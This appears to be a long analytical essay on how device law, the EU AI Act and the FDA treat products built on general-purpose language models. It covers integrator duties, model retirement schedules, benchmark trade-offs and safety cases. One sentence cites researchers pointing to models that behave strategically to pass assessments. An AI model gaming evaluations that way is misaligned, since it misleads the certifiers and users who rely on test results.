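Suppose a clinic buys access to a general-purpose model and builds a symptom checker that tells patients whether to come in. Because the clinic has chosen a medical purpose, it is the manufacturer and must produce the evidence needed for certification. If a software firm sells the checker under its own name instead, the firm has that duty. Device law requires nothing of the model's developer in either case. EU law lets a health institution build devices for its own patients without certification by a notified body if it meets several conditions, including showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. The institution must still meet the general safety requirements.

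In the US, the clinic could also avoid device law by offering the checker only to its doctors and showing them the reasons for each suggestion. This relies heavily on the doctors to judge when to follow the software, and reviewers in the Kenyan trial often faulted doctors' decisions about that.

### Where wording and features change the answer

Real products are often harder to place than these three. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, thought professional use of it could bring the company under FDA regulation. OpenAI markets the service as not for diagnosis or symptom screening. The Petrie-Flom Center argues that this disclaimer isn't enough to escape regulation, especially as OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. The name "Health" does seem to indicate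 the product's purpose. But US law also excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and much health advice fits that description.

Companies, clinicians, regulators and patients discussed such boundaries at the MHRA's workshop in February 2026. Their views are not MHRA policy. Participants said that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but might be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They were unsure whether "you are anaemic" is a diagnosis when "your iron is low" is not.

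The delegates also thought that a chatbot saying "You have this disease" would probably be a device, whereas one saying "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user and so didn't suggest a medical purpose. But they said a disclaimer should not outweigh what a product does. These views are hard to reconcile, because a developer could train its model to put "may" in every answer as a disclaimer, and a frightened person would probably react much as if the "may" weren't there.

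The FDA is leaning towards judging the substance of what a model says. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, under the approach the agency is considering, an instruction would still count as an instruction even if the model added "talk to your doctor". The agency would also look at how whole conversations are likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions.

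Adding a feature can also change how the law classifies a product. Numan, a UK healthcare company at the workshop, sells a health coach built on a language model as a wellness product. It planned to add explanations of customers' own blood tests, and delegates thought that interpreting one person's medical data might make the coach a medical device. TORTUS, another company at the workshop, makes software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. It has declared its product a class I device and wanted to know when note-taking becomes decision support.

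The MHRA has published guidance on AI note-takers for clinicians, many of which it says run on general-purpose models. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check are not medical devices under the current rules. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could still kill someone. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* says the MHRA expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse, and considers a label such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate where a design change could reduce the risk. For products outside device law, however, this expectation is largely a recommendation.

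### Models and high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds separate duties for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is something people can use, with an interface and other software around the model. The Act's term for the responsible company is "provider", which roughly means whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

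The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, give integrators certain information about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model's capabilities create systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. These duties don't require providers to show that a model can perform a particular task, such as reading an infusion order.

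Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs independent assessment under another EU law. A class IIa symptom checker is one example. A system can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, exam marking and emergency patient triage. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate enough for its intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose much as medical device law does, but adds "the specific context and conditions of use", which is close to what safety engineers call an operational design domain.

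The intended purpose of most AI systems determines whether they are high-risk. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the European Commission's draft guidance to that effect. According to Osborne Clarke, assessors would determine the purpose from all the documentation, marketing and instructions, so a disclaimer in the terms of service would count for less if the advertisements contradicted it.

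Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) confirms that the AI Act and device law apply together to medical devices. The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own legislation, but future rules under that legislation must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In 2026 legislators made a similar arrangement for machinery. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that the Commission may also limit the AI Act wherever a sector's own law contains similar requirements, so the division could change again.

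### When an integrator becomes the provider

An integrator that builds a new system on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that system from the start. The firm behind the hypothetical ordering tool would therefore be its provider.

A company or hospital can also become a provider by changing what an existing system is for. If an emergency department adopted a general chatbot to triage patients, the chatbot would become a high-risk system, and the hospital would replace the original company as the provider of that particular system. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it also replaces the original provider.

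The original company must then cooperate with the new provider and give it the information it needs, unless the company had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid part of the work by writing one sentence, though it must still give integrators the basic information about its model.

An integrator that fine-tunes a model may also become the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it does if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning a large model on several thousand old infusion orders would use a tiny fraction of that.

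The dates for these duties changed when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Duties | Who has them | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model's developer | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
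| High-risk AI in products under other EU laws, such as medical devices | The system's provider, usually the manufacturer | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. For three years, the Act's duties on models will apply without its duties on AI in medical devices. This gap matters less for the clinic's symptom checker, because device law already requires evidence about it, than for uses such as recruitment, where no older product law requires an independent assessment.

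### The FDA and language models

The FDA said in a discussion paper published in August 2026 that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Its announcement of the paper invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance.

According to Innolitics, the FDA would assess the finished device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". In briefing documents for an earlier meeting of its advisers, the agency had said that a generative AI device may query a model that is not itself a device. The FDA's approach is thus consistent with the narrow claim about models on their own, but not with the broad claim about products that contain them.

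The agency suggests ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though the software only supplies information. Functions for patients might rank higher because patients can't easily check the answer.

The higher a function is on the grid, the more evidence the manufacturer would need. Testing would begin with benchmarks for the complete device. One would cover weight-based dosing and unit conversion, which the hospital ordering tool needs. Another would test whether the device recognises emergencies without sending everyone to hospital. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, with options ranging from running the device on past patients' data, to trials in which staff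 never see the output, to a full prospective study.

The FDA compares assessing generative AI devices to assessing doctors, whom medical authorities don't examine on every case they might meet. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual representative testing. A random sample doesn't have to cover the whole range, but conversations are hard to test because what a patient types next depends on what the device has just said. A manufacturer therefore can't simply replay old conversations to test a new version.

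The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because in Bean and colleagues' trial the chatbots' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using them. The FDA's proposal partly allows for this by testing the finished product and adding clinical confirmation.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this because trials test only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring would help detect changes in a supplier's model. But it finds rare injuries only after patients have suffered them, and even then someone has to notice that the device was the cause.

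### The UpDoc clearance

The FDA has already cleared a product that contains a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance of UpDoc, prescription software for managing insulin, to 23 December 2025. The company announced the clearance six months later.

UpDoc talks with patients by voice or text and guides them through changes to their insulin. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA put the product in the same category as drug dose calculators. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, the agency's summary describes software that records blood glucose, meals and symptoms and carries out dosing instructions set entirely by a physician.

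MedTech Dive nevertheless reported after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That is hard to reconcile with the clearance, unless the reporter didn't count a language model that doesn't make the medical decision. The company had also only reached pilot deployments when it announced the product.

UpDoc is a limited counterexample to the broad claim because its model can't choose a dose. The model could presumably still mishear a glucose reading and pass the wrong number to an algorithm that works correctly. The clearance doesn't show that the FDA would accept a model that set the dose itself.

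### The UK National Commission

The MHRA set up a commission of outside advisers to review the British rules. The commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), came out on 10 September with 44 recommendations. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

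*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists among the main proposals that the MHRA should consider a "function-based approach" to software. This recommendation has the clearest consequences for general-purpose models. If the MHRA used the approach to decide what counts as a device, the decision would depend more on how the software behaves and less on how its seller describes it. That would be a considerable change, but the Commission asked the agency only to consider the approach, and accepting the recommendation doesn't commit the government to a particular legal test.

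The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device. According to HTN, it is concerned that manufacturers declare many AI products to be class I themselves, which leaves regulators with little understanding of the risks, and that some products may need more than self-registration before use. Other recommendations would help after a hospital has bought a product. Manufacturers would have to make versions traceable, and some devices could enter use in stages, at first only with healthcare providers that had shown they were ready. These measures would suit the clinic's symptom checker well, but they would do less for the person asking an ordinary chatbot about chest pain, since no hospital is involved.

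### Whether purpose-based law leaves a gap

Critics of the present law think it rewards developers for saying as little as possible about medicine. A company can knowingly answer many customers' questions about symptoms and still avoid device law by telling them not to rely on the answers. The law-review article *Doctor Chatbot* used two case studies to argue that even the AI Act and device law together could leave some medical risks poorly managed.

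The delegates at the MHRA's workshop also argued that a company limiting its regulated product to what it has tested may lose customers to a general chatbot that answers everything. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

The argument for purpose-based law is that the company choosing the use can best assess it. A clinic knows its patients and what happens after the software gives its advice, while the developer would have to prepare for every clinic, and for law firms and schools. Premises 1 and 2 support this argument, because someone required to assess the software without knowing its use would produce mostly irrelevant evidence.

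However, an integrator may not have the means to carry out this duty. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that companies building on another firm's model may not be able to see how the developer trained or evaluated it, or when it changes. This is a reason to make developers share more information with integrators, which can be done without moving the whole duty to developers.

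The defence is much weaker for the person with chest pain. The patient chose the use, so the company on which the law places the burden doesn't exist, and no regulator would expect a patient to produce a safety case.

Judging products by function would cover this case, but it might cover too much. A general chatbot will try to diagnose almost any disease if someone asks. If that made it a medical device, its developer would need evidence for every disease or have to make the chatbot refuse. Refusing has downsides for people who can't see a doctor, and the benefit is uncertain. Chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' trial chose the right care about as often as the control group, so making 2024 models refuse might have made little difference on average.

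A narrower change would apply device law whenever a developer builds a separate health product or trains and advertises a model for medical questions. The developer is then also the integrator, so it has chosen the use and can sample the questions people ask. The American test of objective intent already seems broad enough to allow this, if the FDA chose to use it. Symptom questions typed into an ordinary chatbot would remain outside device law. For those, a regulator could perhaps require evidence about a few dangerous failures, such as not recognising a heart attack, without treating the whole chatbot as a medical device.

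## Why developers favour generality and frequent replacement

Premise 4 is that developers have weak commercial reasons to gather evidence about heart attacks or infusion orders, and that they replace their models before anyone else can finish gathering it. If their reasons were stronger, regulators would have less need to demand this evidence. The claim about motives is mostly an inference from how the business works, because companies keep the figures that would test it private. The claim about replacement is much easier to check, because developers publish the dates on which they withdraw models.

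### Who pays for evidence about one use

Training a large model costs the same whether ten firms use it or ten thousand. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training (the figures here are invented). If 10,000 firms use the model, each must pay $100,000 for the developer to recover its money. If the developer had trained the model only to read infusion orders, and 20 firms wanted it, each would have to pay $50 million. The developer therefore has a strong reason to look for improvements that most of its customers will notice.

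The cost of gathering evidence about one use can't be spread across as many customers. The hospital ordering tool needs about three million checked orders, which would take pharmacists 25,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at $60 an hour. If the firm behind the tool pays the developer $200,000 a year for access to the model, and half of that is profit, the developer would need 15 years to earn the money back.

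The firm could pay for the evidence itself, and it is better placed to do the work because it has the orders. But some of the evidence would be just as useful to its competitors. Every company that handles drug doses would benefit from a large set of checked unit conversions, but each would prefer that another paid for it. A developer could solve this problem by charging all of them a little more, which is roughly what selling a medical edition of a model would mean.

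Developers' advice to their customers fits this picture. On its *Model deprecations* page, which lists the models it is withdrawing, Anthropic advises customers to test their applications thoroughly on the replacement. OpenAI suggests running representative requests through both the old and new models and comparing the results. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the integrator to pay for the testing.

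OpenAI has also been closing some of the tools an integrator might use for this work. It scheduled its service for running customers' test suites to close on 30 November 2026 and directed users to another product, Promptfoo. It stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning in May, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A firm that planned to train an OpenAI model on several thousand old infusion orders would have to make a special arrangement or go elsewhere. One possible reason for the fine-tuning change is that general models now do so well on specialist tasks that few customers still need it, which would mean developers favour generality partly because it works well.

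Coldicutt and colleagues think that breadth itself makes general-purpose models harder to assure for narrow, safety-critical uses. They point to models that behave strategically to pass assessments and models that guess wrongly. The second problem doesn't seem to depend on breadth, since a network trained only to spot pedestrians also guesses wrongly. Coldicutt and colleagues still expect the large developers to keep refining general models whatever critics say, and suggest that smaller, narrower models from other companies may be a better opportunity.

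### What a general ranking rewards

Customers choosing between models often look at rankings. A prominent one is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Executives at the developers evidently follow it too. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" after a new Meta model overtook all of Google's on the index, leaving Google's best in tenth place. This is only an anecdote, but a developer mocked by rivals over a general ranking has a reason to work on whatever that ranking measures.

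Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes the version of the index introduced in October 2026, which gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. None of its nine tests is specifically about giving drugs or driving cars, so a developer that halved its model's dosing errors might not rise in the ranking.

The index does include one property that concerns certifiers, how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. But a developer can do worse on this measure and still climb the ranking, as two Google models show. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points more on the index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. On a test of factual knowledge, Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly, ten points more than Argon, but its "hallucination rate" was 11 per cent, up from Argon's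 4 per cent.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Carbon failed on fewer questions, so the two rates apply to different totals and are easier to compare when converted into answers per 1,000 questions.

| Per 1,000 questions | Argon | Carbon |
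|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 | 580 |
| Wrong answers | About 21 | About 46 |
| No full answer | About 499 | About 374 |

Carbon leaves 125 fewer questions unanswered but gives 25 more wrong answers. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer is less than about five times as bad as no answer. That may well be true for someone doing a quiz. In the ordering tool, an unanswered order goes back to the doctor, which takes a minute, whereas a wrong one might injure a baby.

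The ranking's weights favour Carbon's trade-off, since accuracy on this test counts for 10 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Carbon therefore gained about 1 index point for its extra right answers and lost about 0.35 for its extra guesses. The rest of the nine points came from other tests.

The comparison's settings look fair. Developers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, which can change the results a good deal. Artificial Analysis ran Carbon on "high". It labels Argon "high" in another comparison in the same article, though not beside the hallucination figures, and "high" was the most effort Argon offered. More effort isn't always better. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives a later model's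 score on one document test as 33.4 per cent at high effort and 28.0 per cent at the setting above. An integrator would have to fix the effort setting as well as the version.

The version of the test matters too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15 per cent for Argon in September, before the firm revised the test. Comparing that figure with Carbon's 11 per cent from October would suggest that Carbon guessed less than Argon, when it in fact guessed more.

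This does not mean that Carbon would misread more infusion orders, because the questions were about general facts and premise 3 applies to bad results as much as to good ones. Carbon's rate was also the second lowest of any model the firm had tested, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50 per cent. But a customer who moved to Carbon because of its ranking would have got a model that guessed more often, even though the ranking showed a clear improvement.

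### Commercial reasons to serve regulated buyers

Developers also want to sell to hospitals, banks and aircraft makers, which dislike unexpected changes. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and gives an earliest possible retirement date for each new one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a customer who wants to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Developers probably offer these terms because customers ask for them.

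Developers' promises about retirement dates leave them some flexibility. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A promise about dates also provides stability but no evidence of safety. An integrator can use the extra months to run its own tests, but the developer still hasn't tested the model on infusion orders.

Products for a single sector come closer to supplying that evidence, because their developers have chosen the use. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an example, and Google makes a line of models for robots. But developers that choose a sector may still replace their models quickly. Google says it launched version 1.6 of its robotics model on 14 April 2026 and gave 16 days' notice that it would shut down version 1.5. In July, it announced that it would shut down 1.6 at the end of August, about four and a half months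 after its launch. Google labelled both versions as previews, which companies don't usually recommend for serious work, but anyone whose robot depended on one would have had very little time to test its replacement.

Developers sometimes delay a release for safety reasons. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders while it gathered feedback and improved the guardrails, then released it generally 13 days later. This is some evidence that competition does not override everything. However, Google seems to have been guarding against a danger that the model poses wherever it is used, and such a delay does little to help a hospital.

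Liability may turn out to be a stronger incentive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A developer could then face claims over a use it never studied. It might respond by gathering evidence about that use, but it could more cheaply forbid the use in its terms or ask integrators to cover its losses. It isn't yet clear which response the courts will encourage.

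Coldicutt and colleagues put more hope in purchasing. They want organisations that buy AI products, or build on other firms' language models, to demand detailed risk assessments and better information about the models' origins. A single clinic probably can't insist on this, but a national health service could, for example by refusing any product whose supplier won't keep the same model version available for five years. Coldicutt and colleagues suggest exploring purchasing power, but don't report a case where it has changed a developer's behaviour.

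The first half of premise 4 seems right for an ordinary integrator with an ordinary contract. It is weaker for a buyer large enough to pay for evidence, and weaker still when the developer itself sells the finished product.

### Releases and withdrawals

Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, then Hydrogen and Neon in November. Earlier in the year, it released four versions of its cheaper Flash model in 106 days. These figures overstate the problem for certifiers, because the Gemini 4 models weren't all successors to one another. Hydrogen was for low-cost everyday work, and Neon was a faster, less expensive alternative to Carbon. Before Argon, Google had also gone more than seven months without releasing a model above the Flash class.

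A new release does not harm a certificate if the old version remains available. In September, Artificial Analysis reported in a headline that GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. But in November, OpenAI still recommended GPT-6 Sol in its list of withdrawals as the replacement for two older models, so a firm that had chosen it in its first week could keep using it.

Integrators have to worry about how quickly developers withdraw models. Anthropic says it retires models to make capacity available for new ones. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an email that OpenAI sent to customers, gives the company's reasons as reliability and a simpler choice of models. A model occupies expensive chips whenever it is ready to answer, even if few people are using it. As most customers move to a newer version, the cost of serving each remaining customer rises, and a hospital with a certified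 product is likely to be among the last to leave. Dedicated capacity deals with this by making that customer pay for the chips.

Anthropic is unusually open about the disadvantages of replacing models: users who value a particular model have to migrate, researchers can no longer repeat and compare studies, and retirement brings safety risks. It has also promised to preserve the weights of its past models and hopes to make them available again eventually. Retired Claude models therefore still exist, and bringing one back for a certified product would mostly require money and contracts.

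### Keeping the same version

Change control requires the manufacturer to know when its product has changed. When the product uses a model bought from another company, knowing this depends on which model name the product uses in its requests.

Some model names refer to a fixed version. For instance, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" includes a date and should always lead to the same model. Other names can be reassigned to a different model. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to one model from January 2026 and another from May. If an integrator had used that name in a certified product, the product's model would have changed in May without any action by the integrator.

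Even if a product requests a model by a fixed name, it can receive a different one once the developer withdraws the original. Google often redirects such requests to a newer model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year, but by 8 October it was sending all requests for that model to version 3.8. Anthropic and OpenAI instead stop answering requests for a model they have shut down, so products that still request it fail.

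Argon will soon be withdrawn too. It became generally available on 13 October, and Google announced its withdrawal on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. From 15 December, every request for Argon will go to Carbon. An integrator that chose Argon because it so rarely guessed will have had the model for nine weeks after general release, and two weeks' warning of the switch. If nobody at the integrator reads the announcement, its product will keep working, but with a model that gives about twice as many wrong answers on the test of factual knowledge.

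Redirection is convenient for most customers, but an outright failure might be preferable for a certified product, because staff would notice it and go back to entering pump settings by hand. This works only if the hospital has kept the old procedure and nobody needs the tool at the moment it stops.

Integrators can also find it hard to learn when a model will be retired. In September, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated two of them on 2 November and began redirecting their requests on 1 December. A customer asks about a third model in the family in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum. According to one Google page, the model had no shutdown date, but according to another, for a different service, it would retire on 20 October 2026. Both could have been correct, because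 different services may keep the same model for different periods. Anthropic also warns that some partners selling its models set their own dates.

The controls around a model also change. Developers used to let customers set the "temperature", the amount of randomness in an answer. An integrator might have set it to zero so that the same order would nearly always produce the same reply. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic's newest interface rejects it. An integrator who relied on it in a safety case would need other evidence that the tool behaves consistently.

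*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* treats outside control of updates as one reason traditional safety cases don't suit these products. An assessor normally assumes the configuration stays frozen after certification, but an outside developer may change the model, sometimes without notice. An integrator can't inspect the weights on someone else's servers, but it could send the same 1,000 orders every night and compare the replies. This test would probably reveal a large change, but it would easily miss a new error that occurs once in 100,000 orders.

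### Twelve months to assess, eighteen months to use

Suppose that assessing the ordering tool takes 12 months and that the developer keeps each model version available for 18 months. If the firm begins the assessment on the day a version comes out, it can sell the certified tool for six months before the developer withdraws that version. If it first spends three months choosing a model and building the product, it can sell the tool for only three months.

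To avoid a gap in sales, the firm needs a certificate for the next version by month 18. It therefore has to begin the second assessment by month 6, when the first is only half finished. After that it must begin another every six months, so it always has two in progress. The time for which it can sell each version is

months available − months before the assessment starts − months of assessment.

If the developer kept each version available for five years, a prompt 12-month assessment would allow 48 months of sales instead of six, and the firm would need only an eighth as many assessments for the same total months of sales.

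The actual lifetimes of model versions vary widely. The table below gives the time, to the nearest month, from each version's date or general release until its developer shut it down or redirected its requests. Some of these shutdowns have not happened yet. The table also shows how much time a firm would have had left if it had started an assessment on the first day and the assessment had taken 12 months, or the 502 days that the FDA spent on Baxter's syringe pump. The dates come from the developers' schedules, including an older OpenAI list, *Deprecations*, for GPT-4 and a Google list for the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

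| Version | Available for | Left after 12 months | Left after 502 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 29 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 16 months | 4 months | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 2 months | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | None | None |
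| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 months | None | None |

The hypothetical 18 months is therefore rather generous for recent models, and longer than an integrator can count on when choosing a model. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for its current models are mostly about a year after release, so a firm that started a 12-month assessment on release day would have no guaranteed time left to use the model when it finished.

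Baxter's case was slow. The FDA aims to decide on that kind of submission within 90 days, not counting the time the company spends answering its questions. But the 502 days began only when Baxter submitted its finished evidence, so they leave out the time spent collecting it. To study rare injuries, the Kenyan researchers would have needed a larger trial lasting nearly two and a half years. If they had begun it when GPT-4o's August 2024 version was released, they would have finished about three weeks before that version was shut down, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 they would have got less than halfway.

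Certification would be even harder in aviation. US rules give a company five years from its application to certify a new type of airliner, and none of the model versions in the table lasted that long.

The second half of premise 4 is thus true only of slow assessments. A firm that could assess a new version in a month would have had plenty of time with any model in the table except Argon. Most replies to premise 4 are ways to shorten the repeat assessment or make each version last longer.

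### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain future changes to a device at the same time as the device itself. The manufacturer sets out these changes in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends that the plan describe each change, give a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device stays within its intended use.

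For the ordering tool, the planned modification might be a move to a newer version of the same supplier's model, with the same drugs, patients and hospitals. The protocol could require three million test orders without a dangerous error, no response slower than five seconds, and a new check of how often the tool asks doctors to clarify. The firm would have to set these limits before seeing the new version, so that it couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

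The arrangement works best when the manufacturer trains its own model and knows what it intends to change, such as adding images from another make of scanner. A firm that orders its model from a supplier can't describe the next version, because the supplier may not have trained it yet, so it can describe only the tests that version will have to pass. The FDA wants planned modifications to be specific, so it might refuse a plan to accept whatever model the supplier releases next, or might restrict the plan to functions where a mistake does little damage.

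A plan also doesn't oblige the supplier to wait. If the new version fails the protocol and the supplier withdraws the old one the following week, the firm has permission to use only the withdrawn version.

### Rerunning the tests

Once pharmacists have checked the three million orders, the firm can reuse them, because the right pump setting for an old order doesn't change when the supplier releases a new model. If each order takes two seconds and the firm sends 100 at a time, the whole set takes about 17 hours, which is quick enough even with two weeks' notice. At Carbon's standard prices, with 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) going in and 500 coming out for each order, the run would cost about $42,000, compared with $1.5 million for the original checking.

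This is a good reply to the claim that frequent replacement makes evidence worthless, and it seems the most practical one. It works less well if the firm has to repair something between runs. Suppose the new version makes six dangerous errors, and the firm rewrites its instructions until all six disappear. A second run on the same orders with no errors doesn't support the limit of one in a million, because the firm has fitted its instructions to those orders. The firm needs new orders and pharmacists to check them.

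A test suite can also miss a change that nobody thought to measure. Google warns customers moving from Argon to Carbon that the newer model may think for longer on complex tasks, which can raise cost and waiting time. It advises them to review how long their software waits for a reply. A firm that scored only the final pump settings might approve the new version and then find that requests to it timed out on a busy ward.

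Evidence about how people use the model is the hardest to repeat. The firm can't recruit a hundred doctors overnight to learn whether they notice the new version's mistakes, and simulated users were a poor substitute in Bean and colleagues' trial. An automatic rerun can therefore update the safety case's evidence about the model's answers, but it can't show whether doctors respond to the new answers as they did to the old ones.

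### Keeping a copy of the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it. The developer can't withdraw or alter that copy. For example, OpenAI plans to close its hosted version of the speech recogniser Whisper in February 2027, but it published Whisper's weights in 2022. A car maker with its own copy could keep using the same model for as long as its computers lasted.

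An integrator has to freeze the software and hardware that run the model as well as its weights, because they can also affect the results. Companies often round the weights to save memory, which makes a slightly different model. Still, the integrator controls all of these, and engineers have long experience of freezing software and hardware.

Open weights let the integrator control when the model changes, but they don't supply the missing evidence about training. The integrator can examine every weight and still not know what text the model was trained on, unless the developer published that too. The integrator also takes on work that the developer used to do. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer of a hosted model may fix it for every customer, but the owner of a frozen copy has to fix it alone, and the fix is a change that needs assessment.

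A hospital keeps changing after a model is frozen. Doctors will begin ordering drugs that didn't exist when the developer trained the model, and the mix of patients will shift. The old test results will apply less and less well to the new orders, even though the model hasn't changed since it was certified. Meanwhile, newer models may have stopped making some of its mistakes. Ordinary medical devices have the same problem, but syringe pumps seldom improve as much in a year as language models do.

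### Safety cases that are updated

If the model and the hospital both change, the safety case could change with them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes a set of tools for this. One would help the developer or owner of a system build the case and update it after every round of design or testing. Another would help a government body or accredited assessor check that the case was complete and the evidence genuine. A registry would store each approved version so that an auditor could trace what had changed.

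In the ordering tool's safety case, the firm would label the claim about dangerous errors with the model version it tested. When the supplier changed the version, the software would mark that claim, and every claim that relied on it, as unsupported. The claims about the pump's motor and its alarms would remain supported. An assessor could then concentrate on the part that had changed, which should take much less than 12 months.

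Someone still has to decide whether the updated case is good enough. If an authorised body makes every decision, its staff become the bottleneck, and a supplier that releases a model every few weeks could keep them permanently busy. If the manufacturer decides for itself, as under a predetermined change control plan, the result is only as good as the limits the authority set beforehand.

The software would also need a record of which claims depend on the model, and some of these dependencies are easy to miss. In the ordering tool, the model was limited to one dangerous error per million orders on the assumption that the guard and the clinician together would overlook only one in 100 of these errors, so that one per 100 million orders reached a patient. Suppose a new model makes half the permitted number of dangerous errors, but the remaining ones look more plausible, and clinicians who have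 come to trust the tool check it less carefully. If they and the guard now overlook three in 100, then 1.5 dangerous errors per 100 million orders reach a patient, which exceeds the tool's limit even though the model passed its test.

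## Assessing a model before its use is known

A developer can't study every use its customers will find for a model, but it could do part of the assessment once for all those uses if it wrote down its assumptions about them. Car engineers already have a procedure for this. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop and assess a part before anyone has designed the car it will go into. Such a part is called a safety element out of context.

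### How a supplier assesses a part without a car

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German association of electrical and electronic manufacturers, explains how this works for software. One example is a steering column lock, which must not engage while the car is moving. The lock's software receives the car's speed from another computer over the vehicle's internal network. If a fault changes the reported speed to zero, the lock could engage while the car is on a motorway.

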